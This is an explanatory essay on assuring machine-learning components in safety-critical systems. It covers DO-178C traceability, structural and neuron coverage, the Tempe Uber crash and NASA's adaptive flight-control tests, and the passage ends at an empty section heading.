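# Assuring learned software in safety-critical systems when its behaviour is not specified

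## What learned software gains and gives up when nobody specifies its behaviour

Safety-critical software, such as the software that helps fly airliners, brake cars and dose patients, could kill people, wreck property or harm the environment if it failed. Engineers have long built it in roughly the same way. They write down what the system must do, refine those requirements into a specification exact enough to test against, write code to match, and keep records that tie each piece of code to the requirement it serves. Assurance is the work of showing, to oneself and then to a regulator, that the result is safe enough to use. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* names two properties that this work relies on heavily in aviation and similar fields: traceability to requirements and predictability.

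Machine learning suits tasks that nobody can write a specification for. An engineer collects examples, picks a type of model, and runs a procedure that adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often millions of them) until the outputs fit the examples. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a shift from deduction to induction, in which training extracts from data the rules that programmers used to write. Goodloe gives the example of a classifier for photographs of birds. Its developers may have gigabytes of pictures, but it is hard to say what a specification of a hummingbird would be.

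An airliner on final approach might use a camera in its nose and a neural network that locates the runway in each frame. The network and the processing it needs to run form a *learned component*, one whose input-output behaviour came from fitting data. The autopilot that uses the network's output is ordinary code with *specified behaviour*, meaning written requirements fixed in advance what it should do.

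Some assurance vocabulary applies to both conventional and learned software. Verification checks that software meets its requirements, and validation checks that the requirements were the right ones. If the requirement is to place each runway corner within two pixels, measuring the error is verification, and asking whether two pixels is good enough to land on is validation. Certification, in the definition that Tambon and colleagues use, is a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service conforms to specified requirements. Aviation also gives each item a design assurance level based on the harm its failure could cause, from A (potentially catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and higher levels require more evidence. A runway finder that steers the aircraft during landing would have a level near A, while one that only draws a box on a screen for a pilot who is also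 looking out of the window would have a lower level.

### Inputs that nobody planned for

A hand-written program checks its input against criteria that somebody chose. When an input doesn't meet them, the program may reject it cleanly because a programmer wrote a branch for that case. If nobody wrote one, the program may stop with an error or carry on in a state whose meaning nobody defined. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) note in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* that the standard for the programming language C leaves some legal statements without a fixed meaning, so their effect can depend on the compiler.

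Stopping when an input can't be handled is safe only where something else can take over. In August 2023 the software that processes flight plans for the UK received one containing two different waypoints with the same name. It could not extract a valid UK portion of the route and shut itself down. The backup applied the same logic to the same plan and also shut down, all within 20 seconds, according to Computer Weekly. *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* (iTnews) reports that more than 1,500 flights were cancelled, though the software had handled 15 million plans since 2018 without losing both systems. The operator, NATS, concluded that safety was maintained throughout, which is believable because controllers could process flight plans by hand. Nobody could take over by hand on the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal velocity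 only a fifth as fast, and a velocity-related value grew too large for the software to convert. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) records that both inertial reference systems failed simultaneously, and the launcher veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

A trained network has no branch for the unexpected input, because it has no criteria to miss. It is a function *y = f(x)*, where *x* is the list of pixel values and *y*, for the runway finder, might be eight numbers: the horizontal and vertical positions of the runway's four corners. A small network of this kind computes

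*f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂*

where the *W*s and *b*s are parameters set in training and σ is a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Multiplying, adding and replacing negatives all work on any numbers whatever. A picture of a runway therefore yields four corners, and so does a picture of a cow or of the inside of the lens cap. Designers can add a confidence score, but the score is one more output of the same arithmetic. *Fragility in AIs Using Artificial Neural Networks*, a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, contrasts this with animals, which do a double-take when something looks odd. Most networks receive their data passively and answer once.

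### A runway, a snowfield and a motorway

Suppose a second team builds a runway finder by hand. Their program looks for two long straight edges that converge towards the horizon within a set range of angles, checks that the surface between them is within a set range of greys, and looks for white paint. Both this program and the network work on an ordinary runway in clear weather.

When snow covers the runway, the surface is white, the colour test fails, and the hand-written program reports no runway. Anyone who had read the colour threshold could have predicted this. The network may still find the runway from the edge lights, the shape of the clearing or the position of the taxiways, though no engineer told it to use them. It may instead put the corners around the ploughed strip, which is narrower than the runway. Engineers cannot tell which it will do by reading its parameters.

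The third picture shows a motorway, which is long, straight, grey and painted with white lines, so the hand-written program accepts it as a runway. This is a dangerous mistake, and it shows that rules can fail by accepting the wrong picture as well as by rejecting the right one. Still, a reviewer could have predicted it by checking the rules against a photograph of a motorway. The network's answer depends on its training. If every training picture contained a runway and the network can only output four corners, it will place them somewhere on the road. If the training set included motorways and the network can also output "no runway", it may get this picture right but then get a canal wrong.

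In the hand-written program, a single threshold causes the snow failure, and an engineer can change it without touching the rest. The network's behaviour is *holistic*, meaning that it arises from all the parameters acting on the whole picture, so there is no separate part for snow that an engineer could inspect or repair. The team can add snowy pictures and retrain the network, but retraining can also change its answers on every other picture.

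### Deterministic software can still surprise people

A neural network can be deterministic without being predictable, though people often say "unpredictable" when they mean random. Once training ends and its makers freeze the parameters, the runway finder is deterministic in that the same picture gives the same eight numbers every time, provided the hardware works and the arithmetic runs in the same order. It is predictable only to the extent that people can say beforehand what it will do, including how it will fail.

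Ladkin and colleagues show that a deterministic program can be unpredictable even when it involves no learning. A pseudo-random number generator is fully deterministic, yet its purpose is to produce numbers that nobody can predict without running it. Their other example is a loop that repeatedly replaces *x* with *λ(1 − x²) − 1* and then reports whether *x* is below 0.5. For some values of λ, the result is chaotic. With λ = 2, a small error in *x* roughly doubles on each pass, so an error in the sixth decimal place grows large enough to change the answer after about twenty passes. Every step is exact school algebra, but the practical way to find the output is to run the program.

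They wrote this to rebut the view that determinism rules out statistical reasoning about software. If people cannot tell which inputs will make a program fail, they are uncertain about its failures, and statistics is the ordinary tool for uncertainty. For the person assessing the runway finder, proof that the network is deterministic shows only that tests are repeatable, not that the network will handle the next picture correctly.

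### Tolerance and stability

"Robust" is similarly ambiguous because it refers to two properties. Tambon and colleagues, describing one research project's aims, use robustness to mean that a system keeps working outside its usual operating conditions. This property is called *tolerance* here, meaning acceptable behaviour on inputs that the designers did not foresee, such as the snow-covered runway.

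The other property is *stability*: little change in output when the input changes little. Goodloe gives the usual formal version for a classifier *N*. It is locally robust at an input *x₀*, within a distance δ, if

*‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ implies N(x) = N(x₀)*

for every *x*. In words, no picture within δ of the original gets a different label. For a runway finder that outputs positions, one would ask instead that the corners move by no more than some small amount. Networks can fail this test badly. The *Communications of the ACM* viewpoint cites networks trained on stop signs that fail to recognise a sign after somebody alters a small percentage of its pixels, the kind of input that researchers call an adversarial example.

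Neither property guarantees the other. A program that always reports the runway in the centre of the frame is perfectly stable but useless. A network could cope with snow, dusk and unfamiliar airports, yet the runway position it reports could still jump sideways when a few pixels change. The stability formula attracts a good deal of research because it is one of the few specifications anyone has managed to write for a network that interprets pictures. But it covers only pictures close to those somebody already has, and a picture of a snow-covered runway is very different from one of a clear runway.

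### The exchange as a claim

The common view that moving from brittle hand-written software to learned software exchanges predictability for robustness, in the sense of tolerance, is clearly partly right, as the snow picture suggests. But the history includes exceptions: some hand-written software has failed in ways that surprised its users, some learned components have brought no tolerance, and adding a learned component has sometimes made a system easier to predict.

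### Brittle experts

The word "brittle" entered this discussion through expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that held a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. McCarthy (1984), in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE*, called these programs brittle because they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually failed to recognise their own limitations. His main example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. When a rule's pattern matched the facts in the database, MYCIN carried out that rule's action. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and on a par with experts in bacterial disease.

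Outside that domain it failed in two different ways. When a user entered a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it returned "unrecognized response", which is a harmless kind of brittleness. When a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of the disease long before then.

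The cholera answer partly undermines the first half of the exchange, since here a rule-based program was confidently wrong, much as people fear a network will be. Although the failure surprised users, a careful reader could have foreseen it from the list of things MYCIN's variables could stand for. The list covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, infection sites, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death, so no rule could weigh how fast a drug works against how fast the disease progresses.

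In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) gave the same diagnosis of software that meets problems its builders had not foreseen. They added that working from a detailed "spec" had proved of little use for ill-structured problems. Their remedy was to write down an enormous store of everyday knowledge by hand, and they doubted that machine learning would scale without it. For perception, at least, engineers have since turned to machine learning instead, and Goodloe reports that they use it because it currently performs best.

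### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the software computed, moment by moment.

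The system detected objects with lidar (laser ranging), radar and cameras, and classified them as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other". It predicted each object's path from its tracking history and a goal based on its label. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, and could assign a pedestrian near a crosswalk the goal of crossing. It assigned pedestrians elsewhere no explicit goal, but might still predict a crossing from their measured movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It assigned "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system discarded that object's tracking history.

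| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
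| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, and the system tracked her until impact, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the system changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. Whenever a label lasted, the system used the goal assigned to that label to predict that she would continue up the next lane, clear of the car. It first registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response to avoid violent braking for false alarms. After the pause, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. In that situation it was designed to give an alert and slow gradually instead of braking hard, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

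A rough calculation suggests that the car could just about have stopped in time if, 2.6 seconds before impact, the system had labelled the pedestrian as a person crossing and braked at once. The car was then a little under 50 metres away, and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's own limits on braking force and on how abruptly braking could build up.

The NTSB found that the design of the software in the Tempe crash did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians, which makes the crash a failure of validation. Much of the software did what its designers intended, but they had not allowed for something that people do every day. Sorting objects from sensor data is ordinarily a job for trained models, and the flickering labels look like poor stability, because they changed abruptly while the pedestrian's appearance changed gradually. But people programmed the goals, the discarding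 of her history and the one-second pause, and those assumptions turned an uncertain label into a confident prediction that she would stay out of the way. The crash is therefore a poor example of the dangers of neural networks. The combined system also had too little tolerance and was hard to predict, and about 50,000 earlier trips by Uber's test fleet on the same route had not led anyone to fix the gap.

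The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone as the probable cause, rather than the software. They listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

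### A network for damage nobody had described

NASA's experiments with a modified F-15 fighter tested whether learned software could help an aircraft tolerate an extreme change in how it behaves, such as a system failure might cause. The goal, according to Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, was better odds of survival after such a change. Unlike the runway finder, these networks kept learning in the air. The flight computer compared the aircraft's response with that of an ideal model and, 80 times a second, adjusted the network's weights in proportion to the error, so it didn't need to be told what had failed. A damping term kept the weights from growing without limit.

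Nobody could write down in advance what the network's weights would be after a failure, so the engineers specified what they could around the network. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes pass-or-fail tests against written "shall statements", and monitors that would disengage the network and revert to conventional control. In simulation, the team made the network command a sudden, sustained pitch up. The first monitor tripped at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft on to about 10.5 g. A redesigned limiter kept the aircraft to about 2.3 g under the same fault.

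The main trial simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. With one stuck, pulling the stick back gives half the expected pitch and a lot of unwanted roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 worst. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found that the network did not consistently improve the ratings. Pitch response generally got better, but one pilot encountered a rolling oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response feed each other, and rated the roll handling 7 in two of three failure settings. The pilots had also learned to fly the impaired aircraft without the network's help, and one pilot's fine-tracking rating with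 the network off improved from 5 to 3 on a second attempt.

The pattern of those oscillations is more informative than the averages. After the initial jolt, the three failure settings were mechanically almost indistinguishable, but the pilot met the oscillation in only two of them because the weights had settled at different values. The networks were tiny, with six to ten inputs each, so the engineers could look for the cause by varying one weight at a time in a model. They found that it was mainly a weight that fed roll motion into the pitch control. A larger value of another weight would have cancelled the effect, but that weight never grew. The designers had set the software to ignore errors less than 20 per cent above those of a healthy aircraft in fairly vigorous manoeuvres, and the oscillation stayed under that threshold. As at Tempe, a hand-set assumption based on normal conditions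 caused trouble in abnormal ones. Tracing a fault this way is much harder in a network with millions of parameters.

It also allowed a repair, which Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. They changed the networks' inputs, simplified and shrank the thresholds, and slowed the learning during aggressive manoeuvres. With the stabilator jammed at its normal position, the average rating for fine tracking, where lower is better, was 4 with no network, 5 with the first design and 3 with the second. These averages come from a handful of flights, and the researchers say a definitive rating would need more data. In bank-to-bank turns, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with the second design.

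One result is evidence against a simple exchange of gains for losses. In a different simulated failure, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch by altering how its small forward wings responded, a pilot called the aircraft "much more predictable with the neural networks on". The pilot could predict how far the nose would move for a given pull on the stick, in that failure on that day. Someone approving the system would have to predict the software's behaviour before the flight, in failures that nobody has simulated. The first design did poorly by that standard, because its engineers expected it to help with a jammed stabilator and learned of the oscillation from the pilots.

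## Which steps of ordinary software assurance stop working

Regulators cannot rely on test pilots to find faults in an airliner's software, so they judge it largely by how its developers built and checked it. The standard for this is DO-178C. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, says that the American and European regulators both accept DO-178C as the definitive way to show that airborne software meets their rules.

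Under DO-178C, developers refine the system requirements into high-level requirements for the software, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They trace the code back to the low-level requirements. Testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

Engineers call that last measurement structural coverage. They use it alongside the tests, which check for wrong answers, to find code that no requirement calls for. If a line never runs when every requirement is tested, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there, and the developers must find out which. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), the report of an aerospace research project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that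 requirements-driven tests and a readable structure together support the claims that the software performs its intended functions and that it performs no others. Learned components make both claims harder to support, especially the second.

### The runway finder, link by link

Writing top-level requirements still works for learned software. "Locate each runway corner to within two pixels" is as good a requirement for a neural network as for a hand-written program, once someone has also stated the conditions in which it applies.

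A low-level requirement for the hand-written runway finder might set the range of greys that counts as runway surface, and a reviewer can find the line of code that applies it. Nobody can write such requirements for the network. Its developers have training pictures instead, and AVSI judges that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. The set may be incomplete or unrepresentative. A reader can infer a level of safety from a specification but not from a set of examples, because the examples guarantee nothing about the inputs they leave out.

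The code that runs the network in flight, called inference code, is ordinary software. Developers can write exact requirements for its arithmetic, trace every line to them and test the result, and AVSI leaves this work to DO-178C as it stands. But engineers train a network on large computers and then convert it to run on small avionics hardware, and the conversion can change its outputs slightly. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, say that engineers cannot establish whether the converted network still matches the trained one by checking the software item alone, and have to assess this after integration.

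Tracing stops being useful at the weights, the parameters that training sets. A developer can trace the whole file of weights to a requirement such as "run version 7 of the network", but a reviewer cannot learn from that trace why one weight is 0.37 and not 0.36, or what would go wrong if it were 0.36. Inspecting the training images helps only partly, because changes too slight for people to see can alter a network's output. AVSI counts this as a threat to human review, which it calls a cornerstone of current practice.

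Requirements-based tests can still measure a network's performance, for example by showing it a thousand approaches and counting the errors. But engineers can conclude less from them about untested inputs than they can with hand-written code. If a hand-written program handles a surface brightness of 100 correctly, an engineer can read the code and see that the same branch handles 101. A network has no such branch to read, so the argument from tests to unseen inputs is at best statistical, as Goodloe says.

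### A decision with two conditions

DO-178C calls for more structural coverage as the assurance level rises. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which would apply, for example, if the autopilot's ordinary code accepted the runway position only when the network's confidence score was high and the radio altimeter was working.

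| Test | Confidence high | Altimeter working | Correct code ("and") | Mistaken code ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | Yes | No | Reject | Accept |
| 3 | No | Yes | Reject | Accept |
| 4 | No | No | Reject | Reject |

Tests 1 and 4 produce both outcomes of the decision and give each condition both values, but they would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" by mistake. MC/DC catches this mistake by requiring tests to show that each condition independently affects the outcome (Sun et al., *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). Comparing tests 1 and 2 shows the effect of the altimeter, and comparing tests 1 and 3 shows the effect of the confidence score. Those three tests satisfy MC/DC, and the mistaken code fails two of them. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible combinations.

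### Full coverage from one picture

The inference code for a layer of a simple network looks roughly like this:

```
for each neuron in the layer:
    total = bias
    for each input:
        total = total + weight × input
    if total < 0:
        total = 0
```

Apart from the loops, it contains one decision, with one condition. Take a toy network that receives two numbers from an earlier stage: the runway's horizontal position *p*, from −1 at the left edge of the picture to 1 at the right, and the surface brightness *s*, from 0 to 1. It should simply pass *p* on. Training has produced three middle neurons and an output:

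*h₁ = max(0, p)*, *h₂ = max(0, −p)*, *h₃ = max(0, s − 0.9)*

*output = h₁ − h₂ + 10h₃*

The first two neurons together reproduce *p* exactly. The third is the kind of quirk that training might leave behind if few of the pictures showed a very bright surface.

| Picture | *p* | *s* | *h₁* | *h₂* | *h₃* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: runway on the right | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
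| B: runway on the left | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| C: runway on the left, pale surface | −0.4 | 0.901 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.001 | −0.39 |
| D: runway on the left, snow | −0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Picture A alone runs every line of the inference code and exercises both outcomes of the decision, because *h₁* has a positive total and *h₂* a negative one. This single test therefore achieves full statement, decision and MC/DC coverage, and the network's answer is correct. But in snow, the same network places the runway on the right of the picture when it is on the left.

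If a programmer had written the quirk by hand, the code would be something like "if brightness exceeds 0.9, add ten times the excess to the position". A test with picture A would never run that addition, so the coverage tool would flag it and a reviewer would ask which requirement it served. In the network, the same rule is a few numbers that the code reads as data. Bezzecchi and colleagues make the general point that a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage, so the measure no longer distinguishes thorough testing from poor testing.

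### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed measuring how much of the network the tests exercise, instead of how much of the code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold *t* for at least one test input:

*neuron coverage = (neurons with output above t on some test) / (all neurons)*

DeepXplore reports a test of 15 networks, each given ten randomly picked inputs. Code coverage was 100 per cent every time, while neuron coverage, at a threshold of 0.75, was at most 34 per cent, and below 4 per cent for the three driving networks. Two handwritten digits of the same class had 74 activated neurons in common out of about 84, while digits of different classes had only 46 in common, so neuron coverage does respond to real differences between inputs.

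In the toy network, pictures A, B and C reach full neuron coverage but miss the snow fault. Neuron coverage still has some appeal here. With a threshold of zero, A and B activate only two of the three middle neurons, and a curious tester might wonder what the third is for. But picture C activates the third with an error of 0.01, which is two pixels in a picture 400 pixels wide and just within tolerance. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports that Sun and colleagues reached 100 per cent neuron coverage in real networks with a few test inputs that missed several kinds of incorrect behaviour.

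Sun and colleagues therefore adapted MC/DC by treating a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision, reasoning that later layers build complex features out of simpler ones. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines their sign-sign coverage, which requires two inputs for each such pair. Between the two inputs, the first neuron must change sign, no other neuron in its layer may do so, and the second neuron must change sign as a result.

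In the toy network, pictures B and D satisfy this criterion for the third neuron and the output, and they expose the snow fault. But a pair of pictures with the runway slightly left of centre also satisfies it, because a harmless error of 0.01 is enough to flip the sign there. The criterion also takes a lot of work to meet, because two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each contain a million pairs of neurons.

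### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

DeepXplore did find faults, some of them alarming. One steering network correctly turned left on a picture of a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. But the tool simultaneously looked for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagreed, since at least one of them must then be wrong, and tried to activate unused neurons. Pei and colleagues ran it three times on handwritten digits with and without the neuron-activation goal. Adding that goal made the generated pictures 7 to 30 per cent more varied but produced 10 to 14 per cent fewer disagreements. They attributed the drop to fewer repeats of the same underlying fault, which is plausible, though they did not count distinct faults.

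*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier work probably found faults because it searched for adversarial inputs, not because its tests achieved high coverage.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the largest direct test of neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard algorithms that alter pictures until a network gets them wrong, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. By varying the weight on this term, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 pictures each for eight networks that read digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. They then correlated neuron coverage with the share of pictures the network got wrong, for each combination of network, algorithm and coverage threshold, using four thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, only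 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative.

Raising coverage also usually made the pictures less natural, and sometimes left the network's answers concentrated in fewer classes. In one trial, Harel-Canada and colleagues altered 30 correctly classified examples of each digit to raise coverage by about 40 per cent. The network then classified 45 per cent of them as an eight, apparently because even unaltered eights activate more neurons.

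This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, but weaker evidence against using it to measure tests produced in other ways, because an algorithm with two goals usually does worse at each. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65 to 35 per cent as the weight on coverage rose from zero to its maximum, and adding the second goal probably caused some of that fall.

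*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, reports no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and error rates on natural inputs. It reports a positive result for surprise coverage, which measures how far the neurons' response to a test differs from their responses to the training data. That result is doubtful, because *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) included two versions of surprise coverage and concluded that coverage metrics are not a good indicator of fault detection. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined sign-sign coverage by comparing 200 test sets of 1,000 pictures for one image classifier. Sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial pictures (a rank correlation of −0.54).

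Neural Coverage, a newer measure that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops thresholds and tracks how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower the score. If a neuron's outputs on two tests are +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding tests that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by counting a test only if it raises the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same tests 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4 per cent below the highest. An assessor could hardly accept a certificate that depended on test order. The score also has no upper limit, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. The last layer alone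 supplied more than 89 per cent of the score.

### The reply from the defenders

Defenders of these coverage measures can answer that coverage is meant to show what the tests have left out, not to find faults, so the critics have judged it by the wrong standard. Kim and colleagues, who criticise one of the measures, also make this point: in ordinary testing, a single test that triggers a failure usually covers less than a thorough suite that triggers none. They add that most studies have counted only adversarial images as faults and ignored mistakes such as badly chosen training settings. When they tried 101 deliberately flawed versions of a network, the ordinary test set exposed 44, and a slightly altered version of that set exposed 46.

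Code coverage would also do poorly by the same standard. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite Inozemtseva and Holmes's finding that it does not correlate strongly with how well a test suite detects faults, yet aviation requires it. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) says a finer-grained view of coverage should help developers understand and debug a network. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue that measures based on a network's structure give more assurance when combined with measures that ignore that structure.

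The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage can replace structural coverage in DO-178C. When tests leave a line of code unexecuted, somebody can work out which requirement the line serves, but this usually isn't possible for an inactive neuron. A tester could read the third neuron's weights in the toy network and work out what it does, but one of the steering networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested has 82,669 neurons by their count.

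Researchers also disagree about whether single neurons are the right thing to count. Pei and colleagues assumed that each neuron tends to pick out its own feature, while Harel-Canada and colleagues point to one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Even if every neuron responded to only one feature, it would still matter which combinations of features were tested. A single picture of a car and a stop sign could activate the neuron for each, giving full coverage of those two neurons without testing the network on a stop sign on an empty road. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report a similar view from a recent research seminar, that neural coverage provides limited evidence about the safety of a whole system.

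### The Statement of Concerns

Aviation's standards bodies had set out the wider problem by April 2021, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), usually known by its subtitle, *Statement of Concerns*. A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote it to assess whether existing standards are compatible with machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the gaps it identified:

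- Existing standards for systems, software and electronic hardware do not allow for specifications made of data, or for the uncertainty that comes with probabilistic design.
- Development from data upsets the usual ways of capturing requirements, tracing them and setting out a design explicitly.
- A model is only as good as its training data, and gaps in the data can lead to unintended behaviour.
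- Conventional verification and validation are less able to predict or detect such behaviour.
- Designers and users may be unable to interpret or justify what the system does.
- The conventional parts of the aircraft have to cope with the uncertainty in the learned part's output.

*ARP6983 / ED-324*, a 2025 presentation from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, identifies three problems with assuring learned software: it is engineered from data instead of knowledge, people cannot directly understand its design, and its low-level details do not trace to any functional need. The committee has been drafting a new standard to fill the gaps in existing guidance. In 2020, AVSI had already called that guidance "necessary but insufficient" for machine learning.

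The gap concerning the rest of the aircraft also affects redundancy. Designers often run the same software on several computers to guard against hardware failures. AVSI notes that this makes sense only if the software is good enough, which the chain of evidence is meant to show. Both the UK flight-planning system and the first Ariane 5 had backups that failed on the same input as the primary. If assurance leaves more doubt about a learned component, running identical copies does not reduce that doubt.

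### Objections that apply to hand-written software too

Some of these complaints apply to complex software in general. For example, test coverage cannot reveal that code is missing. Uber's software in the Tempe crash made no allowance for jaywalkers, yet it could still have had perfect traceability and full MC/DC, because there was no requirement about jaywalkers to test and no code for handling them that the tests could miss.

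Conventional airborne software doesn't come with a measured failure rate either. AVSI acknowledges that aircraft safety assessments treat software purely qualitatively, assuming that the process for the assigned assurance level gives enough confidence that design errors won't cause a hazard. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot practically establish the confidence that safety-critical software needs. Their argument was about all life-critical software, though AVSI cites it against machine learning.

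Nobody can hold a million lines of code in mind at once, and a large neural network is also too big to understand as a whole. Reviewers of conventional software can read one function at a time and check it against its own requirement. They cannot review a network this way because its behaviour arises from the whole network rather than from parts that can be checked separately.

In conventional software, the closest thing to a file of weights is a large table of numbers, such as air density at each altitude. Running the code that looks up a density does not show that the densities are right, so the table has the same problem as the toy network. An engineer can solve this for the table by checking every entry against physics or measurement, but cannot do the same for the network because a single weight has no correct value to check it against.

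## Setting requirements and choosing data for a task that cannot be fully specified

Nobody can check a network's weights one at a time, so developers have to state what its outputs should be for given inputs. A requirement such as "find the runway" is easy to write down, but nobody knows how to make it exact.

*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) examines this difficulty in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. Under that standard, as in aviation, developers refine safety goals step by step into requirements that programmers can implement. Each step relies on a model of how the world works. For example, designers refine the goal that an airbag must open in an accident into a requirement that it open when acceleration exceeds a threshold. The model behind this rule is too simple,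 and in one court case a pothole had set off an airbag. But engineers can at least study the rule in advance and estimate how often it will be wrong.

Engineers have no rule for recognising objects, only samples. Even thousands of hours of labelled driving data cover a tiny part of what a car can meet, and nothing specifies the right answer for the rest. Spanfelner and colleagues call such a model underspecified, and conclude that it leaves a gap between the safety goals and the software requirements. Testers can show that each neuron works as designed, but this doesn't show that the car will brake for a child.

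Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest that recognising pedestrians is hard to specify fully because "pedestrian" is a human category, and there is evidence that rules can define such categories only partly, with examples needed for the rest. Recognising a runway is also hard to specify, even though published standards set its width, length and markings. The network receives an image, and nobody can list the pixel patterns that a runway 45 metres wide may produce from 3 kilometres away, through rain, at dusk.

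*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the intended function and the specified one. It repeats three causes that Burton and colleagues gave in 2020: a complex environment, a complex system that interacts with people, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. The third cause is easy to overlook. A pilot asked to land on a runway knows without being told not to use one with a fuel truck parked on it, but if software takes over the landing, that requirement has to be written down.

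Salay and colleagues recommend dropping the demand for a complete specification only where the task makes one impossible, and still requiring partial specifications there.

### From a hazard to a number

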